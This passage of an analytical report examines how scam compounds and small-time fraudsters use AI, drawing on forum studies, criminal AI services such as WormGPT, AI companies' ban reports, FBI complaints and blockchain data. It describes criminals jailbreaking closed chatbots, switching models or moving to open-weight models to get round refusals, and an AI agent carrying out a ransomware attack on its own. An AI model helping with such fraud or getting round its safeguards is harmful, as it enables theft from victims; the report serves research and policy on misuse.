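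Griffin and Wei traced cryptocurrency from victims to the scammers' accounts at exchanges and estimated a total of $75.3 billion over several years. Their estimate depends heavily on method, ranging from a conservative $35.1 billion to a liberal $237.6 billion. These figures measure flows and count some dollars twice because scammers move money between their own accounts (DSHR's Blog, 2024). The total grew by about $45 billion between January 2021 and January 2023, or roughly $22 billion a year, which falls between the two headline estimates.

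Loss figures are also uncertain. Americans reported $12.5 billion in fraud losses in 2024, while the Federal Trade Commission estimates the true total at nearly $200 billion. Both figures cover all fraud, including fraud unconnected to scam compounds.

If 300,000 workers bring in between $10 billion and $40 billion a year, they average about $2,800 to $11,000 each per month. Not all of them chat with victims, so the average for those who do must be higher. This range is wide, but it is enough to estimate how much a compound could gain by replacing its workers.

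### What a model saves when labour is coerced

Suppose housing, feeding and guarding one worker costs $600 a month, an invented figure. If he handles 100 conversations at a time and finishes each in four days, he gets through about 750 a month, at 80 cents each. Squire's simulated marketplace frauds, run with a language model, cost 1.5 cents a conversation. A four-day romance scam takes many more messages, so suppose it costs 15 cents. The model would then save 65 cents a conversation, or about $490 per worker each month.

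That saving is between 4% and 18% of what the average worker brings in. A compound with 3,500 workers would save $1.7 million a month, enough reason for its owners to try. The right baseline for a compound is a coerced worker who already has software, so an estimate based on the $20 a conversation in Herley's illustration would overstate the saving by a factor of 30.

Some of the worker's low cost may already come from AI, which complicates the comparison. If automatic replies and translation let him hold 100 conversations rather than 20, a conversation without them would cost $4, and most of the uplift has already happened. Koorimannil's case doesn't settle this, since he had the software throughout and there is no record of a similar worker without it. It is also unknown how many of his 50,000 targets paid.

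A compound that replaced its workers with AI models would also lose the ransoms it collects from workers' families. The $5,300 payment for Koorimannil's release equals almost nine months of the hypothetical upkeep.

There is little sign that AI had begun to replace chat workers on a large scale by the middle of 2026. Satellite images show that gangs had built or greatly expanded at least 25 compounds in Myanmar since October 2025, and the Cambodian network that OpenAI banned had been advertising "chatter" jobs with flights, meals and visas included. Gangs that no longer needed chat workers would be unlikely to do either. However, a gang that had replaced its workers could operate from an ordinary office, which neither satellite images nor survivors' accounts would reveal. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs thinks that scams may soon need no human scammers, but his firm's evidence so far concerns software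 that people operate.

The best evidence of uplift is for reaching new kinds of victim and working in new languages. Koorimannil's targets included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a dairy farmer in Georgia and a widowed tailor in Kurdistan. Another likely Cambodian operation used ChatGPT to write recruitment messages in Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025). Older translation services could handle some of these languages, though probably with more mistakes, so scammers would have had part of this reach without a language model.

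Cheap conversations also make poorer people worth targeting. A gang could afford to spend weeks of a skilled person's time on Chris Colocousis, a victim in Massachusetts who lost $400,000. If a target can pay only $200, a gang spending $20 on each conversation needs one person in ten to pay to break even. With the compound worker's 80 cents it needs one in 250, and with a model at 15 cents about one in 1,300. On these figures, coerced labour had already opened most of this market, and a model would extend it to people who are less likely to pay.

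A model might be more useful to the overseers than to the workers. People forced to defraud strangers have good reason to work slowly or warn the victim. Compounds watched their staff closely even before they had language models, according to a 2023 UNODC report that Di Girolamo cites. Software that translates every chat and scores a target's changing mood could let one supervisor control more people. A developer would have trouble recognising this as abuse, because requests to summarise employees' activity look like ordinary office work. Alibaba's cloud marketplace listed CloudSeven alongside legitimate business products.

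### Raids and relocations

The $600 figure does not include the risk of losing the site. A compound needs buildings, power and a friendly militia, and governments have acted against all three since early 2025.

Thailand's power and internet cuts that February interrupted work only briefly. Satellite images showed rapid construction at several compounds within weeks, and Starlink dishes began to cover the roofs, with nearly 80 on one building in KK Park, according to The Japan Times. Starlink, which has no licence in Myanmar, rose from 56th among the country's internet providers in late April to first by early July. Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability* (2025) distinguishes real crackdowns from "performative" ones, which leave the business intact.

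In October 2025 Myanmar's army raided KK Park and began demolishing it. The government claimed to have demolished 413 buildings, but an analysis of the first wave found 31 flattened and at least 78 partly damaged (Kinetz, 2025, *Myanmar Declares a 'Zero Tolerance' Policy for Cyberscams*). Thousands of workers moved to other scam companies, and advertisements for displaced workers filled Telegram, according to the Associated Press. SpaceX, which owns Starlink, said it had cut off about 2,500 terminals near the compounds, but at least two sites in the area kept using the service.

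The advertising data show some of the movement. Devices that were active in KK Park shortly before the raids appeared in January 2026 at a new compound near Hpakalu. Of the 25 new or expanded sites, at least 13 connected through Starlink between March and the end of May.

Thailand's army captured the O'Smach compound in Cambodia in December 2025, during a border conflict, and said that Cambodian forces had launched attacks from it. The following April, it invited journalists to see the work stations and scam scripts. The objects were probably genuine, but the army chose the site and had a reason to show its opponent hosting criminals. No comparable tour of a working compound has taken place, and most testimony comes from people who escaped, bought their way out or left after a raid, so outsiders presumably know least about the compounds with the tightest security.

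American authorities have concentrated on the services and equipment the compounds buy. Over four days in May 2026, a Justice Department task force worked with Meta, Google, SpaceX and others to disrupt more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts, and seized satellite terminals. The department says it and its partners have restrained more than $700 million in cryptocurrency linked to laundering from such scams. These measures would also hurt a gang that used only language models, since it would still need accounts and somewhere to send the money.

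Raids on scam compounds increase a model's uplift by making workers more expensive to keep. If raids stop a compound's work for two months a year, it loses a sixth of its takings, about as much as the highest estimate of what it could save on labour. A gang can move a downloaded model on a disk, or open a new account for a hosted one. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) worry that if AI replaced the people in the compounds, governments might lose interest in fighting the scams, because much of the pressure to act has come from countries trying to get their citizens home.

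## Studies of criminal forums and of AI sold to criminals

Most of what outsiders know about the models the compounds use comes from survivors, leaked files and the code of a few programs. Small-scale fraudsters leave more evidence because many of them discuss their work on forums anyone can join. They ask which models to use, complain about refusals, and advertise services built on the models. Their posts are the best available evidence of how criminals choose between closed and open-weight models, although some posters lie and others keep their best methods to themselves.

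### The Cambridge archive

Hughes and colleagues searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. The search list also included "model", so many of these threads must have little to do with AI. Two researchers read 3,203 threads closely, and one of them went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

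The researchers picked 300 of the threads at random and another 300 to cover the range of topics. An open-weight model running on their own machines took four days to pick the other 2,603 by looking for discussion of "vibe coding", which means getting a program written by describing it to a model in plain language. About 80% of the model's picks were relevant, but it was nearly always wrong about whether a poster had overcome an obstacle or was only discussing the subject. Forum members have similar complaints about the models they run at home.

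Novices reported little success with AI coding tools. Someone who can't program can get code from a model but can't tell which part has failed or what to ask for next. One member posted a method for disguising malware with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's open-weight model. A more experienced member replied that if this was the next generation of malware, a threat analyst could do the job in an hour a day. Skilled users saved time, mainly on ordinary programming, but used some of it to check the model's work. Many of the reported successes came from people's legitimate jobs and hobbies.

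The researchers later extended the sample to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads. That implies about 11,000 new threads a month since December 2025, up from 2,600 a month before, unless the archive itself had grown. From January 2026, large numbers of members began using Anthropic's Claude for coding, as the software industry was doing. They used it mostly for the general programming that any online business needs. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it.

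For this update the researchers read 575 threads, 548 of them picked out by a language model. They had warned that such picks give a "wholly misleading" picture if used alone, because they are mostly long discussions of AI coding and leave out more common uses. The change is probably real, because a separate count of product names also shows a steep rise for Claude in early 2026. But the update is a poor guide to fraudsters' other uses of models.

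Members also reported that prices for programming work were falling, and that they could finish a project with AI and still make no money from it. Cheaper programmers reduce what a fraudster saves by using a model himself, but AI is partly responsible for the lower prices. A fraudster who has never used a chatbot may be getting some of the uplift through these prices, and a comparison between users and non-users would not count it.

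### Romance fraud and saturation

Coding is a minor skill in most fraud. Hughes and colleagues found larger uses for AI in bots, spam websites, get-rich-quick schemes and romance scams. Some romance scammers used models to talk to more people at once, while others used them to make a few conversations more convincing, with pictures and voices to match the character. One forum member described answering messages in a cloned voice in real time and, in rare cases, making video calls with a faked face. He had started on an ordinary computer and bought better software as the money came in. But another member said that a complicated question could easily expose an AI left to answer messages by itself.

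Members also thought the market was getting worse. They said that people who might once have fallen for a fake girlfriend were now talking to chatbots instead, and that those who remained were suspicious because they had seen so much automated content. Members advised one man who had a real woman working with him to advertise that she was real and charge more.

This affects the bottleneck formula, which assumed that one gang's conversations don't change another gang's conversion rate. Suppose every gang uses the model to triple its conversations from 1,000 to 3,000 a month, and suspicion cuts the conversion rate to a third. Each gang still finds five victims. A gang that didn't adopt the model would still have 1,000 conversations but would find fewer than two victims. A study comparing individual gangs would conclude that the model triples the number of victims, although total losses haven't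 changed.

The evidence for saturation is the opinion of people in one part of the trade, many of whom sell sexual images and chat under a false identity. They may be blaming AI for a decline with other causes, since paid-content sites have drawn away some of their customers. Chatbots are less of a competitive threat to callers who pretend to be from the victim's bank, though these callers will also suffer if people stop trusting calls.

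### Jailbreaks that stop working

Forum members found it easy to jailbreak the early chatbots. After late 2024, according to Hughes and colleagues, working methods became hard to find and usually lasted a few days to a week. By 2026 the jailbreaks that members shared had become elaborate, and some involved switching between several companies' models partway through a task.

Many forum members turned to offline open-weight models instead. A downloaded model is "frozen in time", so a jailbreak that works today will work next year, and members pass around well-established ones. But a downloaded model also never improves, and they found these models much worse and slower than the commercial ones, and expensive to run. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards on closed models hold back large-scale use by beginners, even though a determined person can get around them.

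Criminals would have little reason to run a slow model on a home computer if closed models' safeguards didn't work. The same evidence therefore suggests that safeguards work and that open weights offer a way around them, with some loss of quality. A second study, *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026), gives a clearer picture of how large that loss was in 2025. The researchers used a security company's search tool to collect 12,707 threads from the first seven months of that year. They excluded pornographic material, dubious trading bots and long lists of tools, among other things, and kept 163 conversations from 21 forums, some of which admit members only by invitation or after vetting.

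ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 conversations about legal AI products. Two open-weight families, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, came up in 17 and six. Members liked open models because the models refused fewer requests and nobody could watch what members typed. They broadly agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police, and one advised treating every new chat as a summons to an investigator's office. But DeepSeek also runs its models as an online service, so some members who praised it may never have downloaded anything.

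One forum member asked how long it would take to train a model for writing malware on a single high-end gaming graphics card, and another said it would take months or years. A third begged people to stop recommending models run at home, which he said would never have even 1% of the speed, power and depth of the commercial ones.

For criminals, the main alternative to an open model is often a closed model on somebody else's account. In June 2025, a seller offered accounts with a $250-a-month Google AI subscription for $80 each. A few weeks earlier, a forum member had offered $120 an hour for help choosing and setting up an unrestricted model he could run himself. He was offering more for an hour of help with an open model than the seller charged for an account with one of the best closed ones, though the buyer of a stolen account could lose it at any time.

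Hughes and colleagues suggest another measure of safeguards: the price criminals charge for output that the main chatbots refuse to produce. In 2023 a seller was offering fake nude pictures of real women at $1 each. Customers wouldn't pay even that much if an ordinary chatbot would make the pictures for free. For fraud, the test would compare the price of a criminal AI service with the price of an ordinary subscription. A narrowing gap would suggest that the safeguards were becoming easier to avoid, although competition between sellers would also narrow it.

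### Where Dread's fraudsters mention AI

Sundriyal and colleagues searched their 373,000 posts and comments from the darknet forum Dread for 32 AI-related terms, such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "WormGPT". They found at least one of the terms in 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.3% of the total. All but 83 of these came after ChatGPT's release. The last column of the table below gives the number of these posts and comments each stage would have if members mentioned AI equally often at every stage.

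| Stage | Posts and comments | AI mentions | If spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 193 |
| Getting stolen cards and data | 102,059 | 96 | 302 |
| Sharing fraud techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 506 |
| Forged identities | 16,645 | 30 | 49 |
| Execution (bank fraud) | 6,467 | 3 | 19 |
| Cash-out | 11,231 | 5 | 33 |

The small size of the bank-fraud and cash-out communities only partly explains their low numbers, since both have about a sixth of the mentions that their size would suggest. The first mention in the bank-fraud community came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the cash-out community came after 27 months, in February 2025. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI has hardly changed the later stages of fraud.

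A mention is weak evidence of use, however. A warning that a product is a scam counts the same as a post by someone who relies on it, and the 109 mentions of criminal models by name probably include many warnings. In the hacking community, posts about AI drew no more replies than other posts, so members seem to treat the subject as routine. Among people trading stolen cards, AI posts drew a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts, which looks more like curiosity.

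A lack of posts mentioning AI is also weak evidence that launderers don't use it. The search terms left out DeepSeek and the plain word "AI", so the count misses anyone who wrote only "I got AI to do it". Someone who uses ChatGPT to polish a message to a money mule has no reason to say so on a laundering board. The data also end in January 2026, just as Hughes and colleagues saw AI coding take off. Sundriyal and colleagues acknowledge that AI may not have reached the later stages yet, or that operators may not discuss it in semi-public places. They expect that if models become useful in the later stages, the first signs will appear in the laundering community, because its members discuss their problems at such length.

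### WormGPT and its imitators

In July 2023 a seller began advertising WormGPT as a chatbot for criminals, at €109 a month, and press coverage made it famous. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied this trade in its first year. They searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums up to October 2023 and found 25 advertisements for 14 services. They also studied 198 free chatbots, most with a jailbreak built in, that people had published on two ordinary websites for sharing chatbots. On the one site that published usage figures, these chatbots averaged about 10,600 uses each, nearly three times as many as a sample of popular ordinary chatbots. Early demand for criminal AI therefore went largely to free tools on public websites.

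The 212 cases used eight underlying models. Six were closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and two were uncensored open-weight models that third parties derived from Meta's Llama. Lin and colleagues identified the model in 205 cases, only three of which used open weights. So in 2023, a ban on open-weight releases would have affected almost none of this supply.

The later fate of these services is a better argument for worrying about open weights. By March 2024, only four of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had obtained were still working. Three had stopped on the same day because OpenAI retired the outdated models they ran on, probably without criminals in mind. The only one of the nine known to use open weights was still working. One case proves little, but no developer could have switched that model off.

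Some buyers evidently got nothing for their money. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and a third service and never received access. Other people reported the same about WormGPT. Its cryptocurrency wallets still took in $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023, which shows that people wanted a criminal chatbot. iSpoof, the caller-ID spoofing service, earned that much in less than four days.

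Among the services that were delivered, price did not indicate quality. One that cost $120 a month wrote readable phishing emails in 13% of attempts, while another, sold outright for $10, did so in 93%. Lin and colleagues then showed emails to 83 people recruited online, who recognised 78% of the emails written by criminal AI services as phishing, compared with 69% of real phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. For fake websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. A criminal who paid for one of these services in 2023 would have done better with an old phishing email, so the uplift from its writing was negative.

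The test had limits. Participants couldn't see the sender's address or any links, and they judged nearly two in five genuine emails to be phishing. The AI emails came from prompts in the sellers' advertisements, and three-quarters of them made an urgent demand for money or account details, which readers have learned to distrust. Most of the older phishing emails instead invited the reader to reply or open a document. A skilled fraudster could have asked the same model for that kind of email.

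WormGPT's makers closed it in August 2023, blaming the publicity. Accounts of what it ran on conflict. A user quoted by Dupont and colleagues says it only passed customers' questions to ChatGPT with a jailbreak attached. The sellers of a much-publicised service, which Hughes and colleagues do not name, admitted it was just an unrestricted chatbot. They said it ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021, and that anyone could get the same or better results from a jailbroken ChatGPT. If so, customers were paying to have the setup done for them.

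### Criminal AI services in 2026

The original WormGPT no longer exists. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that the services now using its name share no code with it. Many are wrappers, which are chat windows with hidden instructions that pass each question to somebody else's model. That model is often Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, or Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

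Rapid7, which sells security products, describes a market with several levels. Criminals at the bottom use free tools or stolen accounts. The middle level consists of monthly subscriptions with private support channels. The top level consists of systems costing thousands of dollars, some of which their sellers claim to host themselves so that no mainstream company can cut them off. Rapid7 also calls the market "volatile, uneven, and heavily exposed to hype" and treats most of the brand names as disposable. ReliaQuest, another security firm, explains that few sellers build anything original because an effective criminal AI tool is expensive to make and still unreliable, so most of the trade is in access. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) describes the same preference for sharing tools, prompts and access over developing models.

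Selling access removes much of the disadvantage that forum members saw in open models, since they complained mainly about running a small model on a home computer. Suppose, for illustration, that a server powerful enough for a large open-weight model rents for $3,000 a month. A beginner would not pay that when stolen accounts cost $80, but a seller with 100 customers could cover the rent by charging each $30 a month. Dupont and colleagues found people offering this kind of help in early 2025, including programmers who would install and host models for customers who lacked the hardware or skill.

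In April 2025, one forum member wrote that he was fine-tuning a model to make and answer scam phone calls, on a rented server with 256 gigabytes of memory. He said that it could respond when a victim asked how to know the call wasn't a scam, but it was too slow, and he wanted advice on speeding it up. He planned to give the model away. The study contains no sign that he did, and he may have been exaggerating.

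By July 2026 some of these obstacles were shrinking. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reports that open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading closed ones, and that hackers were growing more comfortable using AI in their routines. But Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because running open models takes technical skill and computing power. The cases Axios describes are mostly break-ins and ransomware, so they are only indirect evidence about scams.

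The clearest signs of demand among ordinary scammers come from Telegram. "Yahoo Boys" are loose networks of West African fraudsters, often young men, who run romance and impersonation scams. Open Measures' *‘Yahoo Boys’ Telegram Channels Adopt AI Tools and New Tactics* covers posts from 2026 in channels that openly identified as Yahoo Boys. Four channels accounted for 6,629 posts, in which scammers discussed tools for swapping faces and cloning voices. Some channel leaders sold "VIP classes" and packages of AI tools to their subscribers.

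Open Measures says that its selection is only partial, and many of the 6,629 posts have nothing to do with AI. The classes show that beginners will pay to learn these tools, which fits the Cambridge finding that they struggle alone. It is unclear whether the students then make any money. A member of one of the forums Hughes and colleagues studied complained that most people who try such schemes fail, and that a few become gurus and pretend to have succeeded.

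### Little disruption, or a market growing up

Hughes and colleagues found no evidence up to mid-2026 of a major change in the structure of hacking, and they advise policymakers not to panic. Rapid7, covering roughly the same months, reports that criminals are paying for AI subscriptions and building AI into their daily work. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Hughes and colleagues mostly asked whether AI had changed who can commit cybercrime and how they organise it, while Rapid7 asked what is for sale. A market can gain sellers, price tiers and customer support even if many buyers are disappointed with the products.

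AI services can also be worth buying without causing much more fraud. A fraudster whose money mules are already at full capacity may keep paying for AI that writes his messages faster, but this only saves him time and doesn't increase the number of frauds he commits.

The two accounts also give different weight to fraud. The Cambridge finding of little disruption is strongest for technical work. Writing approach emails, holding conversations, making pictures and running bots, all tasks that matter to scammers, were a far larger part of what people in the study did with AI. The study is therefore less reassuring about fraud than about hacking. Even for fraud, though, Hughes and colleagues describe an old business growing in volume, with falling returns for many of the people in it.

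Rapid7 and ReliaQuest sell protection against these threats, so they have a reason to report a growing market. Hughes and colleagues are openly critical of AI hype and may lean the other way. Dupont and colleagues, who were also wary of the industry's claims, concluded that in the first half of 2025 criminals were still at the stage of experimental curiosity. They counted 27 criminal AI products, only six of which came up more than twice, and users dismissed many of them as scams or repackaged chatbots. Academics and vendors agree that most of these brands are worthless, so that finding is fairly reliable.

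It is much harder to say how far any of this applies to organised crime, because the Cambridge archive covers forums that anyone can join. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were making criminals a lot of money, people would be selling tools and guides for it on these forums, as they did with earlier innovations. They found almost no such trade in AI agents for running a criminal business. This is a good argument about small-time criminals, who make money by selling to each other and gain status by showing off.

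The forum study is weak evidence about scam compounds. Scam networks were paying for 007TG's tools during the period covered by the first Cambridge sample, but the study didn't detect this trade. A compound buys from vendors it already knows and trains its workers on site, so it has no reason to post on an English-language forum. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that professional groups may behave differently and that some communities have moved to Telegram, Discord and YouTube.

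The study by Dupont and colleagues is a partial check because it includes the more exclusive forums. Members there were also sceptical, but the offers were more advanced. One seller advertised an automated caller that would phone victims of bank and cryptocurrency fraud in several languages and either ask for a passcode or transfer them to a human. He promised to adapt it to each customer's project. Nobody reported whether it worked. Even on these forums, members know that police and security firms read the posts, and some posts come from undercover analysts who have to sound like criminals to stay in. Members also warned each other that a criminal AI service could be a police trap or could secretly copy the stolen data to its maker. A gang with a working system and good suppliers has good reason to stay quiet about it, and running a model on its own server would give it one less supplier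 to worry about.

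## Records kept by AI companies, police and blockchain analysts

Gangs that stay off the forums leave traces elsewhere. OpenAI can examine what scammers type into ChatGPT, the FBI collects victims' complaints, and blockchain firms can follow cryptocurrency payments. These records cover real frauds, including some by organised gangs, but they mostly show that AI was used, not how much uplift it gave.

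### What scammers asked the models to do

The Cambodian network that advertised "chatter" jobs ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and its members posed as police officers and told people to pay fines for serious crimes. OpenAI believes it operated in or around Poipet. Members used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to targets on WhatsApp and Telegram, and to make images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. They also used it to keep records of workers' debts and fines.

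Judging by the scammers' messages, the network may have interacted with hundreds of targets. Koorimannil alone targeted far more people than that in a month, so the ChatGPT accounts may show only a small part of the network's activity. Some of the messages mentioned victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify this and doesn't know the total losses.

Another Cambodian operation, which targeted young men in Indonesia, used more automation, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). It bought social media advertisements linked to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent targets to Telegram, where workers using ChatGPT and automated replies continued the conversation. A "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write messages pressing the target to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers' inputs suggested that they were handling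 hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify these figures either.

OpenAI judged in *Scam operations* (2025) that every scam operation it had banned that year used AI primarily "as a scaling and efficiency tool". Most of the scammers' requests were for simple tasks such as translation. One group staged an investment chat on WhatsApp, with an expert and several keen investors, and translated the conversation from Chinese in a single block.

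Anthropic has also described some improvement in quality. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) reports a recruitment scam whose operators had Claude rewrite poor English to read like a native speaker's. Anthropic thought this made the scam more convincing, but a human editor could have done the same more slowly. Anthropic (2025) later described four fraud cases, including a shop for stolen cards and services that supplied synthetic identities. Businesses like these serve other criminals, so one account can affect many frauds.

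Even if scammers mainly gained efficiency, as OpenAI judged, the uplift could still have been large. In the earlier arithmetic, a gang that tripled its conversations and could hire enough mules also tripled its victims' losses, without any new method. A stronger reason to expect limited uplift is OpenAI's finding that distribution mattered a great deal. In the Indonesian case, targeted advertisements seemed to be a key driver of engagement, and scammers who use a model to write advertisements still have to pay to run them.

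OpenAI has a commercial reason to prefer the view that its product mostly speeds up old scams. It also chooses which cases to publish, so outsiders can't tell how typical they are.

### What happens after a ban

AI companies can see only how people use models the companies run themselves. OpenAI found the Poipet network after a lead from WhatsApp. A tip from Meta, WhatsApp's owner, led it to an earlier Cambodian scam whose accounts translated chats between Urdu and English (OpenAI, 2025). If either group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, WhatsApp and Meta would have had no AI company to warn. The scarcity of open-weight models in these reports is therefore weak evidence of how many scammers use them.

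Knowing what scammers do after a ban would be more informative. If they switched to an open-weight model and carried on as before, the open model would have replaced what they lost and the ban would have achieved little. OpenAI says that scam centres very often try to restart after a disruption, changing some of their behaviour to avoid detection. This suggests that many still prefer closed models, but OpenAI can see only those who come back.

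The closest case in OpenAI's reports concerns propaganda. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report, clearly on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, running on the organisation's own machines.

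This shows that a refusal didn't stop a determined group with open models available, but not that one of those models planned the campaign, since hundreds of staff could have planned it themselves. The user came back to ChatGPT for editing, so the open models evidently hadn't replaced it for everything. The case also involves a refusal rather than a ban, and a state organisation with far more resources than most fraudsters.

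Anthropic's misuse records provide some evidence about how capable a model scammers need. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers abuse, including fraud, that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, in which someone was copying a model's abilities, also involved its Fable or Mythos class, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Fraudsters who get by without the strongest closed models might also manage with a good open-weight one. However, they may have avoided the strongest models because of their price or safeguards.

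### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million. Losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI in 2025 were $20.9 billion, including $17.7 billion from fraud. AI-related complaints made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. This was the first annual report with a section on AI, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), so there is no earlier total for comparison.

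The FBI treats a complaint as AI-related if its information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". That could include complaints from a victim who suspects a voice was cloned, one who invested in a fake AI trading robot, or one who asked ChatGPT whether he had been cheated. The category also includes harassment and extortion. Sundriyal and colleagues describe these as complaints about "AI-enabled fraud", a stronger claim than the FBI's definition supports.

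The count can also miss many cases, because a victim who never suspected AI has no reason to mention it. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved. People aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else. Older people may face different frauds or be less likely to recognise AI.

The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $39,900, nearly twice the $20,700 average for all complaints. However, the FBI's figures for the main types of fraud don't support the conclusion that AI makes fraud twice as damaging. One of these types is business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier to get a company to send money.

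| Type of fraud | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share of all losses of this type | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | 7.3% | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | 1.0% | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Tech support | $19 million | 0.9% | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Romance | $19 million | 2.0% | $30,400 | $40,100 |

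Investment fraud, where losses are large, accounts for 19% of AI-related complaints but 7% of all complaints. If it were as common among the complaints that don't mention AI, their average loss would be about $33,300, and two-thirds of the gap would disappear. In romance scams, victims who mentioned AI lost less than average, even though a chatbot that never tires should be useful to the scammer. Perhaps these victims noticed something artificial and stopped paying sooner.

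Even a perfect count of frauds that used AI wouldn't measure uplift. If every scam behind the $632 million used a model, but the same gangs would have stolen $600 million with human writers and older translation software, the uplift would be $32 million. But if most victims failed to notice the AI, the uplift could be more than $632 million.

Reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if AI caused all of the $893 million in losses, and there were no such losses in 2024, they would account for about a fifth of the rise. The rest must have other causes or involve AI that victims didn't notice.

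### Estimates from blockchain firms

TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) scores AI adoption in cryptocurrency crime at 54 out of 100, up from 28 in 2024. The index covers scams, hacking, ransomware and drug dealing, and scams score highest. TRM Labs scores each type of crime on how common AI is, how many stages of the crime use it and how advanced that use is, relying on its experts' judgement where it can't measure these directly. The score would rise if gangs began using AI at one more stage, even if they stole no more money.

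In the index, mentions of AI in scam reports have grown about 25-fold since 2022, but about half of the increase came from victims who used a chatbot to investigate a scam, so counts like the FBI's can overstate scammers' use of AI. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers were using it to commit them.

Reports in which AI was part of the scam grew about 13-fold, but these include scams that only use AI as bait, such as fake trading robots, which don't require an AI model. Among cryptocurrency scams with active websites, 17% claim to sell AI products.

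Reported losses to AI scams rose about 400-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but TRM Labs warns that this reflects a very small base and one unusually large report. It also says that AI chat has taken over conversations from scripted human workers in long-running investment scams, but says elsewhere that scam compounds still depend on a large trafficked workforce. Both could be true if the software writes the messages and people supervise it.

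TRM Labs' account of ransomware shows that AI can carry out an attack without earning criminals any money. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig disclosed an attack in which an AI agent broke into a system, stole credentials and encrypted files without a person directing the technical work, but the victim had no reliable way to pay. TRM Labs says the bottleneck in ransomware is converting cryptocurrency into ordinary money, where criminals need mules and must pass identity checks.

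Scams with visible cryptocurrency payments to AI vendors took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for other scams, according to Chainalysis figures given to a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026). The vendors were Chinese, often operated on Telegram, and sold face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models. Scams that paid them also received about nine times as many payments a day.

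Unlike AI companies' records, this method can include vendors that use open-weight models, because it tracks payments to vendors. But a gang that downloads a model itself pays no vendor, so Chainalysis would put it in the comparison group, along with gangs that paid for ChatGPT by credit card. If AI helps these gangs too, the comparison understates its effect.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because larger scams can afford more tools. TRM Labs describes a year's deepfake package at about $3,000, which a gang making millions can afford far more easily than a beginner can. Suppose there are 100 large scams, each taking $5 million, and 900 small ones, each taking $250,000. If 60% of the large scams and 10% of the small ones buy AI tools that have no effect, the buyers will still average $2.15 million and the others about $474,000, the same 4.5-to-1 ratio that Chainalysis found.

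Burns Koven gives even larger ratios for older services. Scams that use phishing kits are 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those that buy social media accounts in bulk are 238 times as effective. Sellers would hardly rent out a kit for $200 a month if it multiplied a scammer's takings by 688, so these ratios must largely reflect which scammers buy the services. The same is probably true of the figure for AI.

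Both firms also sell tools for dealing with fraud. TRM Labs offers AI-based software for investigators, and Burns Koven asked Congress to have regulators encourage fraud-prevention technology such as Chainalysis's product. The firms gain if customers believe that AI has made scams much more dangerous, though this doesn't make their data wrong. Their estimates of cryptocurrency scams in 2025 also differ. Chainalysis expects its total to exceed $17 billion, while TRM Labs puts the figure at $35 billion.

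Chainalysis could better estimate the effect of AI tools by tracking the same scams over time. If a scam's daily takings jumped soon after its first payment to an AI vendor, while those of similar scams that hadn't bought AI tools stayed flat, the tools probably contributed to the increase. If its takings were already climbing, the scam may simply have had more money to spend on software.

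## Experiments: how far models help with fraud and how many people they deceive

Experiments can measure how much a model helps with fraud because the researcher decides who gets the model and what everyone else gets instead. Records of real frauds can't show what the same criminals would have managed without a model. So far, researchers have compared models with web searches, old spam emails and trained university staff, but not with the services a criminal could rent.

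### The AI Security Institute's test of 14 models

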